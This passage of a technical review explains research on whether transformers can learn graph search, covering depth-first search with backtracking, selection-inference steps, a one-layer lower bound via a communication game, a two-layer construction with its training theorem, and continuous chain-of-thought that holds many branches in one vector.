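*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* tests whether writing out the search makes it easier to learn. The model reads the edges, the start, the goal and the nodes visited so far, and predicts the next node. The list of visited nodes leaves out the moves back. After A F G H I, the search returns to A and visits B next, so the model has to skip back over H, G and F in a single step. The backtrack distance is the number of nodes visited since the search left the node it must return to. Here it is 4 (F, G, H and I).

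This step doesn't require more layers as the distance grows. A model can mark every edge that leads from a visited node to an unvisited one, then pick the edge whose source it visited most recently. In the example, only A→B qualifies.

Long backtrack distances, like long lookaheads, are rare in ordinary random graphs, so Saparov and colleagues made all distances equally common in training. Models with three layers learned the task at every graph size tested, but with more difficulty as the graphs grew. These results are based on the lowest loss among 15 random seeds, so a typical run did worse.

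With the maximum graph size fixed at 35 nodes, larger models learned from fewer examples. But they needed many more operations in total, because each example takes more computation in a larger model. A larger model therefore helps when examples are scarce, but a program that generates graphs can supply plenty of them.

A seven-layer model trained on ordinary random graphs had trouble with long backtrack distances. Inserting blank tokens at random between the visited nodes largely fixed this. The model has a separate input coordinate for each position, so the blanks probably helped by placing nodes from short traces in positions that only long traces would otherwise reach. The blanks did not make larger graphs easier to learn.

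### Selection and inference

The second experiment splits each step of the search in two. In the selection step, the model names a visited node with an outgoing edge to at least one unvisited node. In the inference step, it receives the selected node and names one of those unvisited nodes. Repeating the two steps eventually reaches the goal, though not necessarily in depth-first order.

Two numbers describe the difficulty. The frontier size is the number of visited nodes that still have unvisited children, and the branch count is the number of children of the node in the inference step. If the search has followed only A→F in the running example, the frontier contains A and F, so its size is 2. If the model then selects A, the branch count is also 2, and the only correct answer is B.

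Saparov and colleagues trained four-layer models on graphs in which every combination of the two numbers was equally common. The models again struggled as the graphs grew, and on graphs of up to 45 nodes, larger models did not learn the task more easily. On large graphs, the models did well at selection but poorly at inference. This is surprising, because checking that a node has an unvisited child seems to require the same information as naming one. Guessing may succeed more often in selection, since any node on the frontier counts as correct.

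### Why one layer is not enough

Ma and Sojoudi also study the task of finding a child. The model reads a list of M edges and then a node q with exactly one outgoing edge, and must say where that edge leads. They define a layer's size as the number of heads times the width times the number of bits per coordinate, which limits how much information attention can bring to one position. They prove that a one-layer model that always answers correctly must have a size at least proportional to M.

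This is difficult for a single layer because it has to look up an edge before the edge's two ends have been linked. Suppose q is D in the running example, so the answer is E. The last position adds up vectors from the edge list. The contribution of the token E in D→E depends only on that token and its position, so it would be the same if the edge started at C. The target tokens therefore provide the same summary whichever edge starts at q, and this summary must contain enough information to recover any of the targets.

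Ma and Sojoudi make this precise with a communication game. Alice has M bits and sends Bob a single message, from which he must recover one of them. Alice doesn't know which bit he needs, so the length of her message must be at least proportional to M. In the corresponding graphs, Alice's bits determine the targets and Bob's choice determines which edge starts at q. If a small one-layer model could solve the task, Alice could send Bob the summary computed from her target tokens, and that message would be shorter than the bound allows.

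With 100 nodes, the construction has 33² = 1,089 edges, and the number of edges grows in proportion to n². A one-layer model that performs depth-first search on all graphs therefore needs a size of order n². The bound is much weaker for sparse graphs. With n − 1 edges, as in the running example, the bound grows only in proportion to n.

### The full search in two layers

A second layer removes this bottleneck. After the first layer's copying step, each edge's target also holds its source, and each node in the trace also holds the node before it. The second layer has two heads:

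- The forward head adds a score to every child of the current node, and subtracts the same amount from a node each time it appears in the trace. Only unvisited children keep a positive score.
- The backtracking head looks at moves into and out of the current node. Each move to a child cancels with the later move back, which leaves a score only for the node from which the search first arrived.

Negative totals are set to zero in each head separately. The forward head has the larger weight, so the model goes back only when there is nowhere new to go. The table shows the scores for weights of 2 and 1.

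| Trace so far | Forward head | Backtracking head | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B 2, F 2 | – | B or F |
| A F | G 2 | A 1 | G |
| A F G H I | – | H 1 | H |
| A F G H I H | – | G 1 | G |
| A F G H I H G F A | B 2 | – | B |

In the last row, F gains 2 from the edge A→F but loses 4 because it appears twice in the trace.

This model has a constant number of heads, width 4n + 3, and on the order of log n bits per coordinate, so its size is on the order of n log n. It could not be much smaller, because the model has to distinguish 2ⁿ possible sets of visited nodes. The reduction is only in the information that attention must carry. Ma and Sojoudi claim no advantage in parameters or running time, since the matrices have on the order of n² entries with either one or two layers.

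### What the training theorem proves

Ma and Sojoudi also prove that training can produce this search, under strong assumptions:

- They set the first layer by hand, along with the parts of the second layer that determine what each head copies. Training changes only where the two heads attend.
- All training examples have the same graph shape, with the node names swapped in every possible way. A chain of three edges leads to a central node with K children, which have no outgoing edges. The goal is unreachable, so the search has to try every child.
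- Only the 2K + 2 moves into, around and out of the central node count towards the loss.
- The initial weights are small and not quite equal. If they all start exactly equal, the backtracking head may never become active.

Because the names are interchangeable, each of the four trained matrices needs only two values, one for matching names and one for different names. These eight numbers can only encode rules that apply to any graph, such as "attend to edges that start at the current node".

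As training time t increases, the forward head's score grows like 2 log t and the backtracking head's like log t, so the preference for unvisited children becomes stronger. The probability of an invalid move approaches zero for every directed graph with n nodes, including graphs with cycles, though the training graph has none. The worst-case loss falls at least as fast as t^(−(n − 1)/n). This bound is slightly weaker than 1/t because no training move goes back to the start. The theorem does not cover graphs with more nodes than the training graph, because the matrices have one row per node name.

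To test these predictions, Ma and Sojoudi trained the model on graphs of 16 nodes with K = 8. The scores grew at rates within 2 per cent of those predicted. They measured generalisation on 64,325 search states from 300 random directed graphs. The hardest states were forward moves from a node with an edge back to the node the search had reached it from. If the running example had an edge F→A, A would receive a score from both heads at F, because the trained forward head doesn't fully cancel the score of a child already visited. The model chooses G correctly only once G's score exceeds A's total. It needed about 500 times as much training to get all such states right as it did for the rest. The experiments used the same hand-set layer and initial weights as the theorem, so they confirm its predictions but don't show what ordinary training would learn.

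### Keeping every branch in one vector

A model that writes out a depth-first search tries branches one at a time, because each node it writes commits it to one branch. Continuous chain of thought avoids this by feeding the vector from the model's last layer back in as its next input, instead of choosing a token. In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu and colleagues prove that in a two-layer model, one such vector can hold every node reached so far.

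Once the first layer has bound each edge at its marker, the current vector attends to the edges whose sources it contains, and adds their targets. The feed-forward part then removes traces of other nodes and makes all the weights equal. Starting from A, the running example gives these vectors:

| Step | Nodes in the vector | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1 |
| 1 | A B F | 0.58 |
| 2 | A B C F G | 0.45 |
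| 3 | A B C D F G H | 0.38 |
| 4 | A B C D E F G H I | 0.33 |

This is a breadth-first search, which explores all branches together, one step at a time. The task is to say which of two candidate nodes the start node can reach. If the candidates are E and I, a valid question could start at B but not at A, which can reach both. After three steps from B, the vector contains B, C, D and E. The model then adds both candidates to the vector. E now counts twice and I once, so the model answers E. This method does not produce a path, because the vector does not record which edges led to E.

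The number of steps needed is at most the graph's diameter. For fixed-depth models that write ordinary text, the best result Zhu and colleagues could cite took on the order of n² steps, but they had no proof that text needs so many. Ma and Sojoudi's later construction needs at most 2n − 2 moves, with a width that grows with n in both cases, so the advantage is smaller than it first appeared. The running example takes 4 steps instead of 12 if the search tries F first, and on a single chain there is no advantage.

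### What trained models keep in the vector

Zhu and colleagues trained two-layer models on questions that take three or four steps. In the first stage of training, the model produced one continuous vector and then predicted the first node on a correct path. Each later stage added one more vector.

The model was nearly perfect, while a two-layer model that wrote text was right about 75 per cent of the time and a 12-layer one 83 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But the written examples apparently showed only correct paths, so the text models had to choose the right branch at the first step. A fairer comparison would use a text model trained to write out its wrong turns too.

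The attention scores show which edges the continuous model follows. The frontier here means the nodes the search has just reached. Apart from the first two, each row of the table is a subset of the row above it.

| Edges | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source not reached | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Source reached | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Source on the frontier | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
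| On the correct path | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

The model follows several branches at first, but by the fourth step it strongly favours the correct one. The similarity between the vectors and the node embeddings shows the same preference. Zhu and colleagues observed these patterns without altering the vectors, so it is unclear how much the less favoured nodes affect the answer.

### Why the other branches survive training

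Each training example shows only one correct path, so it is not obvious why a model would keep the others. *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a simplified second layer, assuming that the first layer already binds edges and that the previous vector is correct. A single number, μ, measures how strongly the vector attends to edges whose sources it contains.

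For each node v, let dᵥ be the number of edges that lead to it from nodes in the current vector. Training changes μ in proportion to

d for the correct next node − the average of dᵥ under the model's predictions.

As μ grows, the predictions shift towards nodes with more incoming edges. If the correct node has fewer incoming edges than some other node, the average d eventually matches the correct node's d, and μ stops changing.

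Suppose the running example had an extra edge B→G, and the vector contained A, B and F. G would then have two incoming edges from nodes in the vector, and C would have only one. If the correct next node is C, μ settles at about 1.5, which makes G's predicted probability 2.4 times C's. If μ were three times as large, the ratio would be about 14. With a loss that accepts any reachable node, μ would keep growing.

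In Zhu and colleagues' simplified model, G has exactly twice C's weight in the next vector for any positive μ, although they conclude that the limit on μ preserves several branches. The limit affects the predictions directly, but it would preserve branches inside the vector only with ordinary softmax attention, which their proof leaves out.

Full two-layer models behaved much as the theory predicts. The difference in attention scores between frontier edges and other edges levelled off after about 125 passes through the training data, but kept growing with the alternative loss. Once the model had learned the first step, it learned the second much faster, and the difference in attention scores also appeared at the third and fourth steps before the model had trained on them. Its final accuracy was 96.2 per cent, with node names shuffled in both training and testing.

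### Provably learnable but hard to learn

Ma and Sojoudi prove that a transformer can learn depth-first search, while Saparov and colleagues find that it is hard to learn on larger graphs. The results are compatible because their conditions differ in several ways.

| | Saparov and colleagues | Ma and Sojoudi |
|---|---|---|
| Training graphs | Random DAGs | One shape, with names swapped |
| Moves back | Left out | Written one by one |
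| What training changes | The whole network | Where the second layer attends |
| Graph size | Varied; up to 35 nodes when comparing model sizes | 16 nodes in the main experiment |

The written format makes Ma and Sojoudi's task easier. After reaching I in the running example, their model only has to return to H, while the other model has to find B immediately. This can't be the whole explanation, because selection-inference also divides the search into small steps and still becomes harder on larger graphs.

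Ma and Sojoudi's graphs all have the same shape, and every trace shows forward moves, visited children and moves back, and little else. A model trained on random graphs has to learn the same rules from examples with many different edge patterns.

The hand-set first layer may matter more. The inference step that is difficult for Saparov and colleagues' models is almost the same as the forward head's task. Because the hand-set layer already binds the edges, the forward head only has to learn to match names. A model trained from scratch has to learn both to bind edges and to use the bound edges, and neither helps much without the other. Zhu and colleagues' models learned both, so this is possible at least for short searches. Giving Saparov and colleagues' models a fixed binding layer would show whether graph size still has an effect.

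Even under ideal conditions, learning could take longer on larger graphs. Ma and Sojoudi's bound on the loss includes a constant that depends on n and K, and for a fixed K, the first phase of training in their proof takes time proportional to n. Their experiments on graphs of 8 to 32 nodes confirmed the predicted exponent, which describes how fast the loss eventually falls, but this doesn't show how long the loss takes to become small. Saparov and colleagues tested models trained on a limited number of examples, and the theorem does not guarantee success within any such limit.
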